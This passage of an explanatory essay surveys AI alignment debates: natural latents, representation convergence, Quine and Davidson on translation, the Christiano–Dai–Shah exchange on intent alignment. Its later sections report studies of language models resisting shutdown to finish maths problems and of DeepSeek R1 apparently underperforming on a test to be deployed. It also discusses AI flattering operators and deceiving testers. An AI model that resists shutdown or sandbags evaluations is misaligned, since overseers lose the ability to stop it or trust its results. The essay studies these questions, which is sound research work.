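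The guarantee also requires redundancy. A mind's only concept for this piece of the world could be a complete recording of X₁. That recording mediates, because someone who has all of X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. A concept of the operator's that is recoverable from every accurate model must be recoverable from this one, and therefore from X₁ alone. By the same argument, it must also be recoverable from X₂ alone. So if the operator's variable mediates, she can be sure of a translation exactly when that variable is a natural latent. Small departures from these conditions lead only to small errors in the translation.

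### A thousand coin flips

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. In 500 flips, the number of heads will usually be between 330 and 370, so someone can estimate the bias to within about four percentage points from either half of 1,000 flips. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the second half by seeing the first. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent.

Suppose the operator doesn't think in percentages and calls coins "heads coins" or "tails coins", depending on which side comes up more often. Wentworth and Lorell calculate almost exactly this case, for two batches of 1,000 flips and a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. One batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the other. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and most of it comes from coins that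 are almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that an AI that knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the operator's label, so its model contains what she means even though it uses a different concept.

The guarantee fails if she cares about something that affected only one flip, such as whether a draught turned the coin over on flip 137. The second half of the flips contains no trace of the draught. An AI could leave the draught out of its model, slightly adjust the chance of heads on that flip, and make exactly the same predictions as one that includes it.

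| Operator's variable | Does either half reveal it? | Does it explain everything that links the halves? | Is a translation guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes, closely | Yes | Yes, approximately |
| Which side comes up more often | Nearly always | No | Yes, approximately |
| A draught on flip 137 | No | No | No |

The answers depend on which two parts of the world one compares. If the draught also blew papers off a desk and moved the curtains, the papers and the curtains would each be evidence of it. A model that explained why the two moved together would have to include the draught in some form.

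### Does "what she wants" qualify?

If an operator has a settled preference for oranges over apples, her shopping in spring is probably enough to reveal it, and so is her shopping in autumn. A model that accounts for the connection between the two must therefore contain her preference in some form. Two accurate predictors of her shopping would then probably share the concept an AI needs for the fruit errand.

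Her behaviour at midnight suggests that she wants the drink, and her regret at breakfast suggests that she doesn't, so together they don't determine a single value for "wants the drink". An accurate AI would have to know about the urge and the regret, but the theorem doesn't require it to have a further variable for what she really wants.

Alice's trips past the closed courtyard fail the test differently, because they never separate her taste from her beliefs. An AI could predict these trips perfectly by tracking the combined effect of the two as a single variable. More information about the operator helps only if it reveals what the operator wants, separately from what the operator believes.

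A wish she has expressed only once is like the draught. If she says "get some fruit" with a guest's allergy in mind, her usual shopping won't reveal that. Asking her helps partly because her answer is a second trace of the same wish.

Even for a natural latent, the theorem shows only that a dictionary exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the two sides still have to find out which words refer to which variables, which is hard. The AI in the vault could have everything it needs to answer "Is the diamond still there?" correctly and instead give the answer a person would believe. The theorem also assumes that the AI and the operator make the same predictions about the two parts of the world. That is reasonable for coins and gases, but the operator of the vault needs help because the AI foresees tricks that she doesn't.

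### Causes among variables already chosen

Another theorem suggests that capable agents must agree about causes as well as observations. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate model of what causes what if it can keep making good decisions after a large enough set of changes to its environment, provided it is told what changed. This holds for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate its model must be.

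Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment she hasn't seen in use. She can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The proof recovers an agent's model from the points at which its decisions change. Suppose a drug does 4 units of good to an infected patient and 6 units of harm to anyone else. A patient comes either from the treated ward or from a ward where nobody is infected, and the doctor knows only the odds. She prescribes the drug when the chance that the patient comes from the treated ward is above 75%. At exactly 75%, the two choices must be equally good. If b is the drug's average benefit in the treated ward, then:

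0.75 × b = 0.25 × 6, so b = 2

If p is the proportion of treated patients who are infected, then 4p − 6(1 − p) = 2, which gives p = 0.8. Her decisions therefore imply that she believes 80% of the treated patients are infected. The same procedure with an untreated ward gives a second figure, and if the two differ, the treatment affects infection in her model.

This works only because the observer knows how much good and harm the drug does, and therefore what the doctor is trying to achieve. Alice's observer had the opposite problem, because it had to find her preferences. The theorem gives no way to discover an agent's goals and its picture of the world at the same time.

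More importantly for mismatched concepts, the proof begins with a fixed list of variables, here treatment and infection. Richens and Everitt exclude changes that add or remove a variable. Two excellent doctors who both think in terms of infection must agree about what causes it, but the theorem doesn't show that a medical AI would arrive at "infection" by itself. An AI that copes with every change the operator can describe must have the information in her model, however it stores that information. But to tell the AI what has changed, someone must already have connected her words to its variables.

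The theorem also applies only to variables that affect the agent's performance. If an AI's score never depended on its operator's wishes, it could be perfectly robust without representing them.

### Whether models grow alike

Theorems about ideal predictors don't establish what happens in trained neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that a single perfect form lies behind the things we see.

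For their main measure, they gave 1,024 pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten most similar pairs according to each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models.

Some other measures of similarity had exaggerated the trend. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can look alike by chance, because their lists of numbers are longer and because researchers search more pairs of layers for the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours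 stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how close.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. The study connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and compared the links. Pairs of models that shared more neighbours also shared more links (a correlation of 0.968 across 204 pairs), and more capable models generally shared more of both. The models agreed less on the lengths of the links. When the scoring gave a link only 37% of the credit if its length differed by about 10% between two models, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original values. Stricter matching also flattened the trend towards greater agreement in larger models.

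*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the closest match for a car may be whatever other car is there. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the share of nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With so many cars available, the vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. The overlap stayed much higher between models trained on the same kind of data.

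The two kinds of model do share broad categories. When Koepke et al. compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement held steady as the set grew. A later study by You et al. used the original 1,024 pairs, so its result doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

Recent gains in ability also did not always bring further agreement. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that newer ones did not continue the earlier trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by tests closer to predicting text.

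If an operator asks for a car, neither kind of model will bring a bicycle. But if she points to a picture of a car and asks for "another one like this", a model that compares poses will bring something different from a model that compares makes. More capability probably would not remove this misreading, because the measurements suggest that the difference comes from what the models learned from. When six language models read the same descriptions of pictures, their rankings of similarity within a category correlated at 0.94–0.98. Longer descriptions brought language and vision models closer together, but only up to about 100–250 words. The operator could still prevent the misreading by saying whether she meant the same pose or the same make.

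### Whether models grow more like people

People learn from sight, touch and one another as well as from text, so two language models may have very similar concepts that still differ from their operators' concepts.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 models with people on 128 everyday objects. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two things was more like a third, and built a map of its concepts from the answers. They then compared each map with one based on millions of similar judgements by more than 12,000 people.

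Larger models had more human-like maps, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and similarity. But after the researchers accounted for other differences between larger and smaller models, the total number of parameters had no clear effect of its own. Training a model to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of similarity. GPT-5.4, included for comparison, was less human-like on this measure than some open models with much lower test scores. This is evidence against the idea that capability alone brings an AI's concepts closer to ours. However, FastText, a far simpler method than any of the language models, also did notably well, so the task may capture only a modest part of what it takes to share a concept.

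In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared how twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin words on ten aspects of meaning, such as space, causality and emotion. Larger models organised the words more like people did, but model size explained only about 16% of the variation in similarity. As size increased, ratings moved closer to human ratings on eight of the aspects, including socialness and drive, but showed no significant trend on emotion or animacy (how alive something seems).

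A flat trend could mean that the ratings already matched well, but Hong and colleagues also tested how well the ratings explained brain activity shared by a storyteller and 22 listeners. In that test, models and people differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness, which are aspects of meaning that people use when they talk about what someone wants. The models are old, so newer ones may do better, and the researchers had to rank them by outside estimates of their size.

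Studies of vision show a similar split between what a model does and how it does it. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), larger models kept getting better at matching behaviour, but their match with activity in the brain's visual areas levelled off. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports the same levelling off in the match with brain activity. An AI may therefore learn to give the answers people give without representing things as they do, which is enough for most tasks but not for reporting on the vault.

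Some concepts are also more likely than others to stay shared. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, points out that physics has changed beyond recognition since the ancient Greeks, but the concept of a dog hasn't changed much. The best way to recognise a dog may always be to look for roughly what people look for. It predicts that very capable AI will invent new concepts in physics and mathematics, and others that are useful only for special purposes, as "pawn" is useful only to someone who plays chess.

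"What she wants" overlaps more than one of these groups. A person reaching for a cup is about as easy to recognise as a dog. But "what she would want if she thought about it" is more like "pawn", because people use it for their own purposes, such as deciding whether to go along with a request. An AI that only has to predict her next action may not need that concept.

### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's reply

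All of these measurements assume there is a fact about whether two minds share a concept. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that often there isn't. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist would naturally translate this as "rabbit", but the word could also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", since all of these are present whenever a rabbit is.

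The linguist can't settle this by pointing first to the ears and then to the tail and asking whether this is the same gavagai, because "the same" also has to be translated. Someone who favours rabbit parts can translate it as "belonging to the same animal as", and the speaker's answer will fit that translation too. Quine concluded that several complete translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

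If Quine is right, an AI that settles on an unusual translation of its operator's words has not necessarily made an error, and nothing it could learn about her would show otherwise. This is usually harmless, because an operator who asks for a gavagai gets a rabbit on any of these readings. It becomes dangerous if the AI adopts only part of a translation. For example, it might read "gavagai" as "stage in a rabbit's life" but read "as many as possible" in the usual way. If she then asked for as many gavagai as possible, it might try to keep one rabbit alive for decades. She would say that she didn't mean this, and her objection would count against that combination of readings, so the AI would have misread her even by Quine's standard.

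*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Similar patterns in two networks do not establish what either network's representations are about, and the number of chance correlations grows with model size. The paper suggests that a stronger test would examine how a model uses a representation in a task. For an AI that reads instructions, that would mean checking what it does with the word "gavagai" as well as which words it represents similarly.

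Donald Davidson rejected the idea that minds could have entirely different concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that we can interpret people only if we assume most of their beliefs are true. The linguist has to start by assuming that the speaker has seen the rabbit too and is saying something true about it. If no such assumption ever worked, we would have no reason to think the sounds were a language or that the speaker had concepts.

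On this view, we can recognise a misreading only between minds that agree about nearly everything else. That makes it look like an ordinary mistake about one subject, which favours Christiano's classification. But Davidson also held that when people differ only in part, we don't have to say that they differ in their concepts rather than their beliefs. If an AI counts carbon-14 stones as diamonds and its operator doesn't, we could say that it has a false belief about diamonds or that it has a slightly different concept of them. Whether the AI doesn't know a fact or has a mismatched concept would then depend partly on how we describe it. There would still be a practical difference between an AI that the operator can correct with a sentence and one that she has to retrain.

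Davidson's argument applies to creatures we can interpret as having beliefs, and the predictor in the vault may not be one. It produces video and makes no claims about diamonds. If nobody could interpret its calculations, his argument would lead us to deny that it had concepts rather than conclude that it shared ours. The operator would still depend on it to guard her diamond, but she couldn't ask it where the diamond was.

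## An imitation of a human asks an oracle a dangerous question

Davidson wrote about interpreting one speaker at a time, and Christiano's definition likewise concerns what one AI is trying to do. But an AI system can have several parts, and one may mean well while another does harm. In the 2018 discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai used the example of such a system to argue that motivation and competence can't be cleanly separated.

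Suppose researchers solve the motivation half of the problem by building a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help the operator. The imitation is only as capable as that person, so the researchers connect it to an oracle, a superintelligent AI that answers questions. The imitation isn't very careful, and it asks a question that causes the oracle to optimise for something harmful. The result destroys the world. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation, competence, or both.

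Rohin Shah first called it a failure of competence. The imitation presumably didn't foresee that its question would destroy the world, and it would presumably say that it didn't want this to happen. On this view, the case is like the knives in the dishwasher, but with a much worse outcome.

Dai replied that it also looked like a failure of motivation, because once the oracle starts its harmful optimisation, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what the operator wants. He thought that if safety researchers had worked out in advance which questions were safe to ask, it would be very odd to say their work did nothing to solve the motivation problem for this system.

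Shah then explained that he had been thinking of the imitation alone. He wouldn't apply the split to the combined system, which contains more than one agent. If someone insisted, he would say that the combined system fails on motivation, mostly because it has no single motivation. He thought the list of safe questions would make an already aligned imitation more competent.

This answer was a problem for Christiano, because his own plan for building aligned AI involved systems of this kind. In the ideal version, known as HCH, a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, and those copies can consult further copies. If the split didn't suit systems with several agents, it might not suit the AI he hoped to build.

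Christiano disagreed with Shah, saying that to the extent "trying" is a useful concept, it applies to systems of many agents as well as to single agents. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when someone asks it a question that sets off harmful optimisation, and the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. For systems whose parts are trying to do different things, he suggested a stricter definition: a system is aligned if everything it is trying to do is what the operator wants. Shah approximately agreed, and said his doubts applied to incoherent systems, not to every system with several agents.

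Dai took Christiano to mean that the system is aligned while the imitation is choosing its question and then becomes unaligned through its own incompetence. Alignment would then be a property of a system in a particular situation, and Dai asked when anyone could call an AI aligned without specifying the situation.

### Whether ignorance can make a system misaligned

Christiano wrote that the imitation "would" ask the dangerous question, so in a situation where it is going to ask, the system is already unaligned before it does. He doesn't quite say that the system changes from aligned to unaligned. The imitation's ignorance is part of why the system is unaligned.

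That is hard to reconcile with his original post, which says that more knowledge makes an assistant better but not more aligned. If somebody tells the imitation which questions are dangerous, the combined system becomes aligned in situations where it wasn't before, even though nobody's motives have changed.

The best defence is that knowledge has this effect only because the system contains an oracle that is dangerous to consult. If the oracle were harmless, a careless question would only waste time. The system therefore has two faults, the imitation's careless question and the dangerous oracle, and whether the failure counts as one of competence or misalignment depends on whether one judges the imitation alone or together with the oracle.

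| Boundary | What went wrong | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The imitation | It didn't know that the question was dangerous | Competence failure |
| The oracle | It optimised for something harmful | Misalignment |
| Both together | Part of the system worked against the operator | Misalignment, in situations where the imitation would ask |

People often live with this kind of ambiguity. Suppose a shop manager hires a security firm without knowing that its guards beat up shoplifters. The manager made a mistake, but the guards meant to hurt people. Whether "the shop" meant to hurt people depends on whether the guards count as part of it, but the manager can dismiss them and check the next firm more carefully without settling that. Dai's example shows that one label can't describe the whole system, but not that the two kinds of fault are the same.

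The defence works less well for a misreading caused by mismatched concepts. Dai's argument that HCH can also be incoherent suggests such a case. Suppose the person at the top asks the copies, "What is a good approximation of the user's utility function?" and then, "What action would maximize EU [expected utility] according to this utility function?" Suppose also that the copies answer the first question with "whatever the operator says yes to". The person at the top has made an honest mistake about what the operator wants, but the copies who work on the second question are now looking for ways to get her to say yes, and flattery may be among the best.

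No part of this system was dangerous at first. The misreading gave one part a harmful goal, so we can't blame a faulty oracle. The outcome then depends largely on whether the person at the top examines the plan before anyone carries it out. If that person understood the difference between wanting something and agreeing to it, they would notice the flattery and stop, but otherwise they would see a plan that scores well.

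A single program can raise the same difficulty. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher in the discussion, noted that inverse reinforcement learning, the method that misjudged Alice, will infer an entirely wrong reward function if its assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough. She asked how to distinguish being wrong about what the user wants from optimising something unrelated to it. Shah answered that the details matter, but that the system she described was not intent aligned. He thought it was even clearer that the system was not corrigible, meaning open to correction.

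His answer suggests that whether the operator's complaints can still change what the system pursues is a better way to separate competence failure from misalignment than whether the fault lies inside the system. The same test applies to the diamond-making AI that settled for whatever its operator says yes to.

### Whether "competence" means "later"

An accurate label can still do harm if it delays work on an urgent problem. A city may correctly classify cracks in a bridge as "maintenance", but if maintenance has no budget until next year, the bridge may fall. Dai had a similar concern that Christiano's definition moved crucial and urgent problems from "alignment" to "competence", implying that they mattered less.

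His examples included helping people to understand their own values better and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Even an AI that means well might corrupt its users' values, for instance by giving people power faster than their moral judgement can develop. It might also produce, at their request, a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

Shah thought the most urgent part was still a problem of motivation. He argued that it should be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help us understand our values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until we do. He was less optimistic about manipulation, because an AI needs great competence to defend people against it and can't take its time acquiring that competence, but he considered that problem further away.

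Dai agreed that the realisation was easy but said actually helping was much harder. He also asked how an AI could tell which actions are high-impact or irreversible before it knows what its users value.

Alex Turner, who had developed a way to measure impact, replied that an AI needn't know the true values. It can check how much an action changes its own ability to achieve a range of other goals, and Turner reported that this worked in his experiments even when the goals were random or simple. Such a measure would be valuable under an ontology mismatch because it uses no human concepts. It would probably stop an AI from burning down its operator's shop, since the fire would affect the AI's ability to do almost anything, but it probably wouldn't stop the AI from buying apples for a guest with an allergy, since the AI could still do nearly everything it could before. Turner accepted that some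 loss of complex values was likely but expected it to be mostly negligible.

Shah's reply also depends on whether an AI's operators agree that difficult philosophical questions about their values need answers. He expected a well-motivated AI to help them if they do, but was very pessimistic that it would take up those questions if they don't. He hoped for social solutions, such as persuading everyone to be cautious. Dai asked why the same hope wouldn't make work on motivation less urgent too, since people could agree to delay AI until that was solved. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on rules for a technology before people start using it than to stop a process already under way.

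Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have written that he liked the broader definition less because it included less urgent problems. He added that alignment wasn't obviously a higher priority than the problems Dai had named. He still wanted to discuss alignment and those problems separately, partly so that people could compare their importance.

The concern about priorities has proved realistic. In their 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of scope. They reason that many people are already working to make AI more capable, and that mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They still recommend guarding against mistakes by keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, having a separate system check its actions, and deploying it in stages. They also say a mistake could do severe harm in military use, or in research that produces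 a dangerous technology before anyone recognises the danger.

Whether mismatched concepts count as misalignment or as mistakes can therefore affect whether anyone works on them. Shah and colleagues count flawed beliefs that come from training as misalignment, so their plan would often cover an AI that misreads its operator through odd concepts. But if a laboratory used Christiano's definition and, like Shah and colleagues, left mistakes aside, it might assign nobody to work on the mismatch.

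They also discuss a similar but milder case. When an AI splits a task into nested parts, the part that solves a small problem may lack information about the overall goals and constraints, and may produce a poor solution. They class this as a mistake. They would probably class an oracle that knowingly caused harm as misaligned, and they say one scenario can involve several kinds of risk.

#### Problems that are hard to see

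Dai has since restated his worry without relying on the word "competence". In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. He argues that they are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed while a legible problem is visibly unsolved, but may well allow it while an illegible one remains. Solving only the legible problems could therefore do harm by bringing deployment forward and leaving less time to solve the illegible ones.

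One commenter doubted that visible problems stop leaders from deploying AI, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had its "MechaHitler" incident. If leaders deploy AI despite such problems, solving them does less harm than Dai fears. Dai also acknowledges an argument, which he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a visible problem first to learn how to solve a less visible one.

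Seven years after the exchange with Shah, Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) still lists manipulation by AI, both intentional and unintentional. Dai adds that many of the listed problems are philosophical, so much depends on how good AI becomes at philosophy. A commenter asks whether AI could become better at philosophy relative to its other abilities, and doubts it, because philosophy relies on abilities as central as precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion. This is awkward for anyone who assumes that competence problems can be left for later, because AI may become powerful enough to need philosophical competence before it acquires it.

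An ontology mismatch is likely to be illegible in Dai's sense. When an AI reports that the diamond is safe, the operator sees a satisfactory answer. Even if she discovers an error, it looks like any other, and calling it a competence failure suggests that the next model will fix it. That may not happen, because the evidence is mixed on whether larger models' concepts come to resemble human ones.

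The wrong remedy can also be worse than none. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish harms caused by an AI's incompetence from harms caused by competence put to a bad use. Training a model to make fewer false statements reduces harms from incompetence, but greater awareness of its situation might help a misaligned model deceive its testers. They present this as a question for experiments and don't measure the effect. In the vault, more capability might likewise remove one cause of a wrong answer and worsen another.

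Jha and colleagues also advise researchers not to treat policy differences as differences in scientific scope. By the same reasoning, whether a misreading comes from a bad aim is a question about the AI, while the decision to work on it this year depends on danger, time and money. Dai's worry is a good reason to stop inferring a misreading's priority from its cause, but it is no reason to say that the assistant who bought apples had bad motives.

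### Intent alignment and outcome alignment

Some researchers have tried to reduce the confusion with a second term. In a later forum discussion, one participant contrasted intent alignment, where the AI's intentions match what is good, with outcome alignment, where its effects do. Another pointed out that this mixes two differences, and listed four possibilities:

| | What the operator wants the AI to do | The operator's true goals |
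|---|---|---|
| The AI intends it | Christiano's intent alignment | No agreed name |
| The AI achieves it | Outcome alignment, for some | Outcome alignment, for others |

The apples case is a failure only in the lower row. The oracle case is too, if one looks at the imitation alone. Using outcome alignment avoids the argument about the system's boundaries, because a destroyed world is a bad outcome wherever one draws them, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to replace the oracle or train the imitation.

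The participant who proposed the contrast also saw it as a drawback that almost any improvement in an AI's abilities could count as work on outcome alignment. Christiano had a similar objection to defining alignment as whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, since most people in AI think their work does that. The participant suggested treating research as closer to capabilities work if it leads to outcomes that are harder to achieve, and closer to alignment work if it leads to better outcomes at the same level of difficulty.

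By that test, teaching an AI to connect its own concepts to its operator's is alignment work, because reporting a theft takes no more skill than predicting one. But buying oranges is no harder than buying apples, so telling the assistant which fruit its operator likes would also be alignment work, and the test can't separate the two cases.

Christiano preferred to reserve "alignment" for what the AI is aiming at and to call the work of finding out what people want "value learning". The second term fits the assistant, which has to learn a person's taste in fruit, better than it fits an AI that has not yet connected anything in its world model to "what she wants".

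## Language models avoid shutdown to finish a maths test

If "alignment" describes what an AI is aiming at, we have to find out what a real system is aiming at before we can apply the word to it. This can be hard even with a full record of what the system did and the reasoning it wrote down. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that several language models avoided shutdown while working through maths problems. At Rohin Shah's suggestion, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment and concluded that unclear instructions were a simpler explanation than a goal of continuing to run.

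*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request easy maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down. The model could not obey both instructions, because it could not submit its answers after a shutdown.

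The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times:

| What happened | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The notice came without warning | 7% |
| The user had warned that a notice might come and that Gemini must comply | 84% |
| The user had also said that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and Gemini would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
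| The shutdown came only after Gemini had submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, got the same result for o4-mini when the instructions made the priority clear.

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early or save them, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini tried to avoid shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In some runs Gemini stopped because it treated stopping as the right way to accept a shutdown. The priority message therefore also included an instruction to keep requesting problems, so the rise from 84% to 100% reflects two clarifications.

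When Gemini had been warned and still didn't comply, its written reasoning always included a reference to finishing the task or at least keeping its progress, and often a suspicion that the notice was part of the real challenge. This suspicion appeared in 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of those with one. Only 16% of the warned runs failed, so failures without the suspicion made up fewer than 2% of all warned runs. The researchers don't report how often the suspicion appeared when Gemini complied, so it is hard to tell how many failures it caused.

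They classed the behaviour as accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They contrasted this with misalignment, in which a model pursues its own agenda. This is very close to Christiano's distinction between a competence failure and a bad motive. They did not rule out a mild preference for staying on, but thought this test was too sensitive to wording to measure one.

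### Two objections

One reader of the study objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. The reader thought the models had worked out that a shutdown would get in their way, but that this reason was too weak to outweigh an explicit order. Users can forbid unwanted means one at a time, but a capable AI will find others that nobody thought to forbid.

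One of the researchers replied that a model may avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, or because training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The first tendency is enough to explain the results. The reader answered that the first is dangerous enough, since an AI that finds a reason to stay on in every new task will behave much like one that always wants to. They disagreed about how far people can control an AI's goals with plain instructions. The researcher thought that if an instruction such as "shutdown always comes first" works reliably, the worst outcomes are fairly easy to avoid.

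The reader also asked whether it would be enough to tell the model that its real goal is to obey the user's intent. The researcher didn't think so, because the model doesn't know what the user intends in such a strange situation. That instruction states the de dicto aim, so if the researcher is right, an AI could have that aim and still fail the test.

However, uncertainty about what the user wants doesn't justify staying on. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that the user would rather have the answers than the shutdown. If stopping wrongly does the user 1 unit of harm and staying on wrongly does 20, the expected harm is 0.8 units for stopping and 4 for staying on. An assistant that cared about the user's wishes and understood these stakes would stop. Gemini's failures therefore need a further explanation, such as its suspicion that the shutdown wasn't real.

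Another reader found the original warning perfectly clear, arguing that someone told to take a maths quiz, and to let go of their pen if anybody comes to take it, wouldn't hide the pen. The researchers instead compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that picking up the key will end the game early may well assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key without ending the game.

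The escape room comparison fits what Gemini wrote, but people go to an escape room to be tricked, whereas Gemini's user had said in advance that it must comply. Taking the shutdown notice for a puzzle is a misreading of the user, and probably an honest one. It would be a competence failure under Christiano's definition, but it might count as misalignment under the 2025 safety plan by Shah and colleagues if training had taught the model to see puzzles where there are none.

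### Clearer wording did not always work

Palisade's fuller study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The researchers counted a run as resistance only if the model got past the shutdown and went on to further problems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how the rate of shutdown resistance changed with the wording of the instructions. With no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88–95% of runs. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the user explained that it should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the user told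 it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

Schlatter and colleagues found that models avoided shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The researchers found this surprising.

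Google DeepMind and Palisade disagree less than you would think from these numbers. As the title of its paper indicates, Palisade attributes the resistance to the unfinished task, not to a general will to survive. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own version of the test and found that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most after clarification.

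Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, and that the other twelve might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. He adds that this was a single task with nothing serious at stake. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from these results. But Grok 4's results cast doubt on the idea that the models just didn't know which instruction took priority. The second wording stated the priority explicitly and lowered Grok 4's rate of resistance by only five percentage points. A more forceful statement of the same priority did work. It therefore seems more likely that Grok 4 understood the instruction and gave it too little weight, though it may also have taken the whole task for a puzzle until the wording became emphatic.

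### What it shows if clarification works

Researchers often test a model's motive by giving it a clearer instruction. If the behaviour stops, they infer that the model had probably misunderstood, but several explanations predict the same result.

| Why the model avoids shutdown | If told that shutdown takes priority | If shutdown comes after the task |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies |
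| It thinks the notice is part of a puzzle | Complies | Probably complies |
| It knows what the user wants but gives more weight to finishing | Complies if the wording is strong enough | Complies |
| It has a strong drive to keep running | Resists | Resists |

Suppose someone initially thinks all four explanations are equally likely. They expect the model to comply with the clearer instruction 90% of the time under each of the first three, and 10% of the time under the fourth, a strong survival drive. If the model complies, the probability of a strong survival drive falls from 25% to about 4%, while the other three remain equally likely, at about 32% each. Google DeepMind's results are therefore good evidence against a strong survival drive, but they can't show whether Gemini misread its user or cared too little about what the user had said.

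A missing concept is equally hard to detect with the clarification test. An AI might treat a shutdown like a power cut, as one more obstacle to work around, without any idea that operators want to be able to stop it whatever it is doing. It will comply if its operator says that shutdown takes priority, but so will an AI that has the concept and ranks it below finishing the task. To tell the two apart, the operator could try to stop them in a way that the instruction didn't mention, then ask each what the operator had wanted. The first would get the answer wrong, while the second could answer correctly even if it had carried on working. The clarification test addresses only one of the four questions about the fruit errand, which is whether information about the operator removes the error.

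The test can also mislead because a change in wording may alter more than the researchers intended. The main example in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a model that seems to fail an arithmetic test on purpose. The model, DeepSeek R1, read in its instructions that the testers wanted to see whether it could be deployed, and in a document that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its reasoning, it often combined the two statements and concluded that the testers wanted a low score.

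When the researchers removed the first statement and made it clearer that the document's warning was not addressed to the model, the rate fell to between 4% and 7%. They concluded that R1 had been confused about what the user wanted. That is plausible, and R1's own reasoning supports it. But the edits also made deployment less prominent, so they could have weakened any wish R1 had to be deployed.

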